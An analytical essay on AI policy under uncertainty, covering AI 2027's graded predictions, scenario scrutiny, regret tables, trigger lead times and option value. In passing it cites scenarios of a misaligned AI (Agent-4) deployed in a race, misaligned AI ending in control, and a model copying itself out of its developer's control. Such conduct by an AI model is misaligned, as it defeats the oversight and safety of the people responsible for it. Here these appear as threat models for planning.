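Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track. It raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 and put it at 70 to 90 percent in August.

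The grade compares actual speed with predicted speed, so a prediction that comes true late still earns partial credit. OpenAI's market valuation is a rough example. In the storyline, valuations of $500 billion arrive in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in about October, after six months, a pace of two sixths, or 33 percent. Its revenue ran slightly ahead of the prediction, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, were well behind. They were predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5.

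The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors reasonably chose the lower figure on the grounds that the real uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

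One of the category scores depends on which version of the original forecast is used. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the longest coding tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical forecast from the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error.

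The authors then used the grade to revise the story's dates. The story's rapid acceleration, or takeoff, runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those two figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved it later still, to mid-2028 through mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. With the August range of 70 to 90 percent, the same division would start the takeoff between March and October 2027.

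A grade for 2025 is weak evidence about any of those dates. It tests the part of the story that extended existing trends, whereas the part that worries governments depends on AI accelerating its own development. The most relevant prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress there was behind the storyline's pace. A METR trial published after the storyline found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. This led the authors to conclude that their starting estimate had been too high, and their estimate for late 2025 ended up about where they had originally put the start of the year. In a comment under an outside review on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member said the low score mostly reflected this correction, not slow growth since.

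Self-grading also leaves room for judgement. The authors had predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots abused their users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample but left it unresolved, because a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke. They had also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and reported that its lead was at most two months. A reader asked how they could grade this prediction without naming the company.

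The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving. People will probably argue about whether those predictions came true, since "scary" and "meaningfully" have no agreed threshold.

### The odds of a whole path

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. Suppose a storyline has ten steps, many fewer than *AI 2027* has, and each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, given the steps before it. The chance of the whole path is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step, it is about 35 percent.

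The phrase "given the steps before it" matters because steps often share a cause. If an AI had automated coding by March 2027, fast progress over the next six months would seem much more likely than it does today. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole path has a chance of about 50 percent. Someone who estimates each step in isolation and multiplies the results can therefore get a figure that is far too low.

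An ending can also be more likely than any single path to it. If five separate paths each had an 11 percent chance and all ended with misaligned AI in control, that ending would be more likely than not. So showing that China probably won't steal a model in February 2027 refutes the story but barely weakens its conclusion. Someone defending the conclusion has to estimate the chances of the other paths too, and a single storyline helps little with that.

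In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. Military planners already work this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that a crisis over Taiwan calls for comprehensive planning even if officials think it improbable, and they want planners to treat AGI similarly. This reasoning justifies preparing for the theft of a model in general, but not a plan that works only if the theft happens in February.

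People rate events they can easily picture as more likely, so a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one even when it is less probable.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using storylines to test policies. Anyone with a proposal would write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, checking at each point what happens next and whether every government and company is doing what best serves its own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a flaw.

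A law that requires safety tests before a company releases a model would miss the most important model in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, a week before its release in July 2027, and they find it extremely dangerous. But OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so the law would not require tests of it. OpenBrain has also promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British know nothing about its most capable systems. A better law would also cover models that a company uses internally. Inspectors would then see Agent-4 in September, but they would have only circumstantial evidence against it, and a Chinese rival would be two months behind. They would therefore also need the power to stop a company from using a model.

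The AI Futures Project found a gap of this kind in its own plans. Its writers wanted a later storyline to include an agreement between the US and China to pause development before either country had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which did not exist yet. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop them, and changed their current policy priorities to match.

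They are harsher about other people's proposals. They ask those who want America to "beat China" what the country would do with a one-year lead. They doubt that retraining would help workers if AI could also do the jobs they retrained for. They argue that making developers legally liable for harm does little once OpenBrain has to choose between using a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing the race.

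In the liability example, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of story. If the main danger were criminals misusing a released model, courts would still be functioning afterwards, and the prospect of damages might make a company more careful. The AI Futures Project concedes this but replies that people can at least argue about which story is more plausible. It also says that a policy that passes the test isn't necessarily good, since it can succeed in one story and fail in many others. Writers can also become more confident simply because they have written something concrete, even while skipping over the parts they don't understand.

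### Tabletop exercises

A person writing a scenario alone tends to let the other actors do whatever suits the story. In a tabletop exercise, different people play roles such as the president, the head of a company and the Chinese leadership, and each pursues the goals of that role. Someone playing the head of a trailing company will look for a way to hold back the leading one, as the trailing companies in *AI 2027* do when they lobby for regulation in July 2027. The AI Futures Project values its exercises because they produce stories in which everyone has roughly followed their incentives.

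The organisers usually set the starting date, how far ahead the leader is and how fast AI improves by default. The players decide how to respond, and a facilitator rules on whether an attempted theft or treaty succeeds. In Intelligence Rising, a game with roots at the University of Cambridge, teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds. In 2024, its facilitators looked back on 43 games and reported that races between teams tended to be destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and players often reached international agreements that proved fragile.

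These patterns are useful for finding problems that a treaty would have to survive, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely a race is. If 20 of 25 games ended in a race, that would only describe what these players did under these rules, which had already given them fast-improving AI and a close rival. The same people might have behaved differently with a five-year lead or slower progress. Players also risk nothing by gambling, and people who attend AI exercises may already expect a race. The exercises also don't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* drew on them.

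### Disputes about what the stories assume

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, rather than in a sudden takeoff. They expect the change to be slow because organisations have to redesign their work around AI and are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore favour making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and warn that drastic measures to head off superintelligence could do more harm than good.

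This objection applies mostly to the later parts of *AI 2027*, in which factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The events up to October 2027 happen largely inside one company that is already eager to use its own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent them. People still disagree about whether AI research would speed up as much as the scenario describes when experiments take time and compute is limited. *AI 2027* allows for both limits, but the size of the allowance is a guess.

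In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses sociology to criticise scenarios in which people lose control gradually, as AI takes over jobs, culture and government without a coup. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so societies slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people would organise, governments would respond, and some countries would adopt AI much more slowly than others. He also thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives.

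Jedlička mainly criticises papers by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, not *AI 2027*, which includes a whistleblower, street protests and angry legislators. Public pressure also helps to decide the vote in its slowdown ending. But in both endings, most people who lose their jobs to AI are soon content because the AI manages the change skilfully and the government is generous. Jedlička's criticism does apply to that part of the story. He doesn't estimate how likely any form of resistance is, so his argument adds futures for planners to consider but doesn't help them decide which to prepare for first.

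He also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail as a result. A storyline about an arms race could work the same way. An official who reads that a two-month lead might decide control of the future has a reason to race, and a rival who sees this has a reason to race too.

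*AI 2027* denies any such aim and expresses the hope that its story does not come true. That intention doesn't determine the story's effects, which could go either way. The same official might finish the race ending and demand stronger oversight, in which case the story would have helped to prevent what it describes. Nobody can measure the net effect, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without the storyline.

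Kokotajlo's group has an audience in government. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. By then the group had published another storyline, *AI 2040: Plan A*, after announcing that its next big project would show how it thinks the American government should act. A story like that is meant to influence its readers, as Shell's scenarios were when the company used them to steer British ministers, and officials should read it as advocacy.

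## Testing policies against the scenarios and setting triggers

A storyline can show that a policy fails in one future. To compare several policies across several futures, planners draw up a table with policies in rows and scenarios in columns, and estimate in each cell the loss under that policy if that scenario came about. The loss includes everything the planners want to avoid, such as money spent, delayed benefits and damage the policy fails to prevent.

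The figures in the table below are invented. The three scenarios are a plateau, in which AI progress stalls; gradual progress; and a take-off, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A government can wait, build capacity, or introduce strict licensing now, which would require companies to get permission before training a frontier model. The number in brackets after each cost is the regret, which is that cost minus the lowest cost in the same column.

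| Policy | Plateau | Gradual | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Build capacity | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| Strict licensing now | 40 (40) | 20 (12) | 20 (0) | 40 |

Waiting does no harm if progress stalls but is disastrous in a take-off. Licensing does best in a take-off and worst in a plateau, where it holds back useful products for no gain. Building capacity is the best option only in the gradual scenario, but its regret never exceeds 30. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore build capacity.

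That answer depends on both the rule and the numbers. A government that instead chose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost would pick licensing, at 40 against 50 for capacity. If licensing cost 25 in a plateau instead of 40, its largest regret would be 25 and it would win under both rules. Much of the argument over AI regulation is in effect about how much licensing would cost in a plateau.

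Neither rule uses probabilities. Anyone willing to state some can compare expected costs. Let p be the chance of a take-off, and let the other two scenarios split the rest equally. The expected costs are then:

- Wait: 10 + 90p
- Build capacity: 6.5 + 43.5p
- Strict licensing now: 30 − 10p

The last two are equal when p is 23.5/53.5, or about 44 percent. Above that, licensing has the lower expected cost. Waiting never has the lowest expected cost with this split. It can if a plateau is very likely, but once the chance of a take-off passes one in eleven, capacity has a lower expected cost than waiting, however the remaining probability is split between the other two scenarios.

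The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers last updated in August 2026, gives a 5 percent chance to a plateau over the next 36 months, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace and 45 percent to accelerated progress. With those weights, the expected cost is 21 for licensing and about 27 for capacity. The institute's accelerated projection includes futures milder than a take-off, so this calculation is an illustration and not a case for licensing. The table can still help two officials who disagree about the odds of a take-off choose between the policies, if they agree on whether those odds are above or below the break-even point.

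A government can also add a row for a policy that changes course, such as building capacity now and bringing in licensing only when a trigger fires. Monitoring adds a little to the cost, so the new row might be 6, 10 and 30. Its largest regret is 10, far below that of any fixed policy. But the cost of 30 in the take-off scenario depends on the trigger firing in time. If it doesn't, the cost is 51, slightly more than if the government had built capacity without a trigger.

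### Larger tables and policies that change over time

Robust decision making extends the table to thousands of columns. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it when the future is too uncertain for a best estimate. Those involved in the decision first agree on their goals, the available policies and the uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model that connects them. The analysts run every policy through the model under a very large number of different assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, and run it again. The scenarios are written last and describe the futures in which a policy fails, so planners don't have to guess those futures in advance, as they do when they write the scenarios first.

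In an early application from 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies get cheaper and how readily businesses learn from one another. A search program found 1,611 futures that were as different as possible while still reproducing the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Mid-century emissions varied among them by up to a factor of ten. The researchers tested four options: no action, a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

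The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two. Of those two, the combination had lower and steadier regret, except where climate damage was small or businesses took up new technology easily. Robalino and Lempert then used the search program to look for futures that would overturn this result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is a better test than most policies get, though it could only find futures the model could represent.

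*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method that adds a time dimension to the table. Planners assume that any policy will eventually stop being good enough as conditions change, estimate when that would happen, and work out what could replace it. They often draw the result like a metro map, with policies as lines and possible switches as stations. Each switch has an early signal that a decision is approaching and a trigger that starts the change. Both have to come before the threshold at which serious harm begins, with enough time between trigger and threshold to put the new policy in place.

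*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's use by flood managers in New Zealand, who had asked for better ways to plan for a changing climate. They learned the method through a game, then used it to draw up a long-term plan that can accommodate changes in how often floods occur. Auckland Council tells its residents that it uses the same approach. As the sea rises and floods become more frequent than an agreed trigger, the council takes additional or different action before the damage becomes severe. Such a plan can be shown to work only when the trigger is reached and the authority changes course, which may take decades for sea-level rise.

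People who want to use these methods in AI policy know of no examples so far. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for using them, and a later proposal there, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, reports no known use. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies but doesn't carry out an analysis. Governments or companies may have done such work in private.

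The main obstacle is the lack of data to check a model against. Robalino and Lempert could check theirs against fifty years of economic data, but nobody has a record of AI systems automating AI research. Analysts could still vary the speed of progress, the front-runner's lead and the time a law takes to pass, and see which combinations make a given policy fail. They wouldn't need to know which combination is true, but they would need to choose a range for each variable, and a policy will look robust if those ranges leave out the conditions that would make it fail.

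### Policies that depend on the timeline

A government with dozens of measures to consider can't build a model for each. Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to sort measures into two groups. The first contains investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technique unlike today's. These include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Measures in the second group make sense only on a particular timeline. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on powerful AI being close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it being further off. Officials should say openly which assumption a measure rests on and revisit that assumption as evidence comes in.

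The line between the groups is hard to draw. The appliedAI Institute lists 33 measures for Europe and calls 20 of them "no regret", meaning worth doing under any of its projections. These include "moonshots" for new AI architectures and support for start-ups, which cost money in every future and could easily achieve nothing. The institute makes international coordination on AI safety conditional on progress continuing, while the RAND team counts forums for such coordination as robust. Five measures, including contingency plans for sudden mass job losses, are only for accelerated progress. But the institute says public procurement cycles take 12 to 24 months, so a government that waited until it was sure progress was accelerating could use up much of the 36-month outlook before buying anything.

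The argument behind these lists, made by those who want governments to plan for short timelines, is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and a country was unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators would be in chaos, and better-organised countries would pull ahead. If it arrived only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s would have paid for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring earlier than necessary, but could have used them all in the meantime.

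Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against acting now. Money that goes to speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules can also severely limit defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. These harms are spread widely and appear slowly, so officials tend to underrate them compared with a vivid catastrophe. Pushed far enough, the argument from asymmetry would justify almost any spending on precaution.

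The two sides mostly have different policies in mind. For the first, preparing too early means some underused evaluators, which is the 5 for building capacity in the invented table. For the second, it means premature regulation, which is the 40 for licensing. The asymmetry is therefore convincing for capacity but open to dispute for licensing. RAND's answer is to look for actions that have value in every scenario. This settles the easier question of whether to build capacity, but it helps little with licensing, because the same restrictions that protect a country in a take-off hurt it in a plateau.

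### Which evidence to wait for

Sarma and colleagues tie different policies to different kinds of evidence because capability, deployment and transformation can come years apart. Security and safety measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, so officials need access to models before release and the skill to test them. Officials also have to judge whether a capability matters in practice, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. In this area the RAND team does accept the asymmetry argument and tells governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

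The RAND team argues that support for research, training and computing should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines. Research programmes take years to mature, and stopping and starting them is expensive. But the team treats faster AI progress as a benefit in every scenario, and so understates how much innovation policy depends on the scenario. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, where developers neglect safety in a race, public money for faster development would leave even less time to fix the problem.

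Governments can wait for data on displacement, wages and productivity before activating labour policies if the disruption takes years. But preparing those policies also takes years, because governments have to fund unemployment insurance, expand retraining and pass laws that let workers keep their benefits when they change jobs. It therefore makes sense to set up these measures early and use the data to decide when to activate them.

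### What makes a trigger usable

A trigger works only if someone can tell whether it has occurred. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make governments rethink any plan built on a long timeline: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials could test for the first by choosing projects in advance and seeing whether a model finishes them. The second is harder to test because people can argue about what "substantially" means and only AI companies can see the work.

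Companies have reasons to withhold such figures or choose a flattering version. For example, the appliedAI Institute reports that AI writes about 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, citing the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of more than 80 percent for merged code (code accepted into its products and systems). Both figures come from the company, but a trigger set at, say, 88 percent might fire on one and not the other. The RAND team wants companies to share standard measures through industry commitments or an agreement brokered by government, and it wants independent evaluators to test the models.

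A trigger also needs a consequence, but Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a strategic response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing governments to specific actions in advance.

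Mengesha proposes firmer commitments through a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The registry would cover cases that fall between companies' current triggers, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

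Nobody has tried such a registry, and companies have reasons to resist one. Vague plans preserve their freedom to manoeuvre and their bargaining power with regulators, as Mengesha admits. The case for binding plans is that people reviewing a decision under pressure can always find a reason to carry on, especially when a rival is close behind. A company can also easily withdraw a promise to itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A workable compromise is to make minor steps automatic, such as a review with a deadline or the release of money already approved, and to decide on major ones when the time comes.

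Legislators can at least require the review. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' AI policies, gives its top mark for updating to policies that name specific technological advances as triggers for review, and the next mark down to those with a clear schedule of regular reviews. This ranking makes sense because AI can change a great deal between annual reviews. The triggers will also need revising. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, advises legislators to allow for replacing the measure a threshold uses, as well as updating its value. For instance, a law with a threshold based on computing power would need a new measure if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less of it.

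### How early a trigger must fire

Suppose a government wants its response in place by the time AI reaches some dangerous level. If capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to fire at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−L/D)

If a government needs 12 months to respond and capability doubles every 4 months, capability will double three times before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 7 months, the trigger can be set at about 30 percent of that level.

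Published estimates support these speeds. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated doubling times of about four months.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
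|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 24% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.3% | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose the level to guard against is a multi-week software project, counted as two working weeks, or 80 hours. A government that needs a year to respond, and expects the length of tasks models can handle to double every four months, should act when that length reaches 10 hours, three doublings short of 80. METR's figure was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This government should therefore have started by February 2026.

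The appliedAI Institute still uses the seven-month doubling time, and extrapolates from it to AI that can work for two weeks on its own by 2029. If a government set its trigger at 30 percent on that basis and the true doubling time were four months, it would have less than seven months to carry out a twelve-month response.

The response time should include everything that happens before officials act. If evaluators take two months to test a new model, the response takes 14 months and the trigger moves from one eighth of the dangerous level to about one eleventh. Progress also arrives in jumps, because companies release models at intervals. If each model is twice as capable as the last, one may fall just short of the trigger and the next may reach almost twice that level. To cover this case, a government has to halve the trigger again.

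The arithmetic works only for measures that keep growing by a steady factor, so it doesn't apply to a test score that tops out at 100 percent. Doubling the task length also doesn't necessarily double the danger. A model that can complete tasks twice as long may be no better at designing a pathogen, or it may have just gained the one skill it still needed to do so.

Shortening the response time often helps more than moving the trigger. If the measured quantity doubles every four months, cutting the response time from 12 months to 6 lets the trigger rise from one eighth of the dangerous level to about a third, where the evidence is much stronger. This is the best argument for building capacity early, because a government that already employs inspectors and has a bill drafted can wait longer before using them.

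### Missed alarms

A test can become unreliable before models reach the trigger it is meant to detect. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If time horizons double every four months, models would get from 16 hours to a two-week project, or 80 working hours, in a little over nine months, and a government could not use METR's current tests to find out when they had. A trigger at 20 hours, one eighth of a month-long project, is already above the range these tests can measure reliably.

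Standard tests also stop registering progress once models solve nearly every problem. The RAND team noted in April 2026 that models remained well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems designed to last much longer than ordinary tests. In September the technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared the hardest tier saturated 14 months after launching it. Evaluators need to have the next test ready well before the current one is saturated. Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady funding decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

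Secrecy, like a broken instrument, can keep officials from seeing a warning sign in time. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that when everyone has an interest in hiding what they know, a sign may become visible only when people have to react. A rival government's secret training run is the obvious example. Officials then have to prepare for several possibilities without any warning.

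Sometimes a trigger fires as intended and still leaves too little time. OpenAI's safety rules have a "High" level for dangerous capabilities and a "Critical" level above it. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. On 1 September, about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, it confirmed the Critical designation and limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company could respond in that time because it controlled access to its own model. A government that began a year's work on defending power grids and hospitals when GPT-5.3-Codex launched would have finished about five months after Astra was confirmed as Critical.

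One company's cyber ratings of two models can't establish how quickly models generally move from one level to the next, but they do show that having defined levels doesn't guarantee any particular amount of time between them.

### Monitoring in practice, and false alarms

The appliedAI Institute tracks four things that could change the speed of AI progress: new model designs, AI agents' ability to work independently, the automation of AI research, and robotics. Each has several signals, and each signal has a current reading and a confidence level. AI tools collect and interpret the news, and the institute's staff review the results. Eight "breakthrough triggers" would cause the institute to re-estimate its probabilities. They include 50,000 humanoid robots in commercial use, several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their research code, and simultaneous scores above 90 percent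 on three tests of AI agents.

The outlook is useful because anyone can see what would change the institute's mind, but some of the triggers would be hard to apply. The institute reports elsewhere that AI already generates most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the trigger on research code may already have been met, depending on whether it covers all code or only research code. The institute also expects a major safety incident to make a plateau more likely, presumably because people would slow development. A government that relied on the new probabilities would then see less need to prepare, even though the incident had just shown that the danger was real.

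SWE-bench Verified, a version of one of those three tests, shows how a faulty test can cause both missed and false alarms. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, out of 500 in the set, that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A capable model could therefore fall short of a 90 percent trigger, causing a missed alarm. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could reach the trigger partly from memory, causing a false alarm.

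False alarms are common when the danger is rare. Suppose the chance of a take-off is 10 percent, and a trigger fires in 90 percent of take-offs and in 10 percent of other futures. Out of 100 futures, the trigger would give 9 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so half of its alarms would be wrong. A stricter trigger might fire in 70 percent of take-offs and only 2 percent of other futures. About four in five of its alarms would be right, but it would miss three take-offs in ten. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

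Which trigger is better depends on the cost of a false alarm. The next table shows expected costs for the earlier invented policy, which builds capacity and licenses companies when a trigger fires. It assumes a 10 percent chance of a take-off and a 45 percent chance of each of the other two scenarios. In the middle column, a false alarm brings in strict licensing permanently. In the last column, officials discover the mistake and reverse it, at an extra cost of 3.

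| Policy | False alarm is permanent | Officials can stand down |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 12.39 | 10.68 |
| Strict trigger | 11.23 | 10.88 |
| Build capacity, no trigger | 10.85 | 10.85 |

If the response to a false alarm can't be undone, both triggers do worse than having none, and the sensitive one does worst. If officials can reverse the response, the sensitive trigger becomes the best choice. The margins are small and the numbers are made up, but the same change in ranking would appear in many realistic cases. A trigger can be sensitive when it sets off something reversible, such as extra testing or a temporary hold on one model's release. A measure that is hard to undo, such as a permanent licensing law, needs a stricter trigger or confirmation from a second source. The lead-time calculation has to include the wait for that confirmation as part of the response time.

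## When it pays to wait for more evidence

A government that waits for a trigger before acting is counting on the evidence to arrive before the harm. Economists writing about land in the 1970s worked out when that kind of delay is worthwhile.

### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to preserve wild land or develop it. A planner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but can't turn developed land back into wilderness. If the planner will know more next year about what each use is worth, preserving the land now has a benefit that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

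Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures this benefit by comparing two ways of deciding. One planner works out the average future benefit of preservation, P, and of development, D, and picks the larger average now. Another waits, learns what P and D really are, and then picks the larger. The option value is the difference between what the two can expect:

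E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

E stands for the average over everything the planner might learn. Suppose P is certain to be 10, while D is equally likely to be 0 or 16. D averages 8, so a planner who decides now preserves the land and gets 10. A planner who waits gets 10 if D is 0 and 16 if D is 16, which averages 13. The option value is therefore 3. It can never be negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the new information.

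Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to a firm that must decide whether to build a factory before it knows what its product will sell for. If the price falls, the firm can't get its money back, so it may do better to wait even when the factory looks profitable today. Fisher showed that the value of waiting is formally the same here as in the land problem. He also pointed out that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still change the decision in response.

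Either condition can fail with AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may not resolve before governments must make major decisions. And if companies deploy a system so widely in the meantime that nobody can withdraw it, the evidence will come too late to use.

Option value can favour either side of the argument over regulation. Keeping options open means protecting the land in the land problem, where development is the irreversible step, but it means waiting in the factory problem, where the irreversible step is spending money. A safety law can involve both kinds of irreversibility. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, note that irreversible damage can lead to stricter policy while sunk costs lead to weaker policy. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, whose owners can't recover what they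 spent on it. For AI, the sunk costs of regulation might include a compliance system that nobody needs or a research team that has moved abroad. Damage from publishing a model's weights could be irreversible because the developer can't recall the copies.

The original result also covers only all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds in more cases than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

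### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one will eventually do harm worth 100 unless the government acts. The government can prevent the harm by acting now, at a cost of 10. Or it can wait a year, learn whether the technology is dangerous, and act only if it is. If the technology is dangerous, it has probability q of doing its harm during that year.

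| Choice | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 10 + 90q | 2 + 18q |

Waiting costs less on average than acting now if q is below 0.44. If nothing can go wrong during the year (q = 0), waiting costs 2 on average, compared with 10 for acting now, and the difference of 8 is the option value. The average cost of waiting rises to 3.8 at q = 0.1 and 11 at q = 0.5.

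If a year of study would expose a dangerous technology only 70 percent of the time, the government would sometimes do nothing and suffer the harm later. The average loss from waiting becomes 7.4 + 12.6q, and the limit on q falls to 0.21. If the study also wrongly flags one safe technology in ten as dangerous, the limit falls to 0.14.

If a study would detect less than 56 percent of dangerous technologies, waiting for it is never better than acting now, even if q is zero. When a study that detects 56 percent finds nothing, the chance of danger drops from 20 percent to 10 percent. The expected harm is then 10, equal to the loss from acting. With a weaker study, the government should act whatever the study finds, so it has no reason to wait.

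The case for waiting depends heavily on what people can undo. Suppose the first year of regulation costs only 4 of the 10, and the government can save the other 6 by repealing the law if the technology proves safe. With perfect evidence at the end of the year, acting now costs 5.2 on average, and waiting is better only if q is below 0.18. If people could instead repair half of any harm done during the year, and the law were as costly to undo as in the earlier example, waiting would be better at every q below 1.

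Someone who wants to wait should be able to say why the harm is unlikely to come within the year and what study would detect the danger, while someone who wants the government to act now should be able to say how it would reverse the action.

### Evidence from waiting and evidence from use

Some evidence arrives without widespread use of a technology, as when researchers test a model in a laboratory while everyone else waits. Economists call this learning by waiting. Other evidence appears only when people use the technology, which is called learning by doing. If this second kind matters more for AI, the advice to wait can become advice to act now, because delaying use also delays the evidence.

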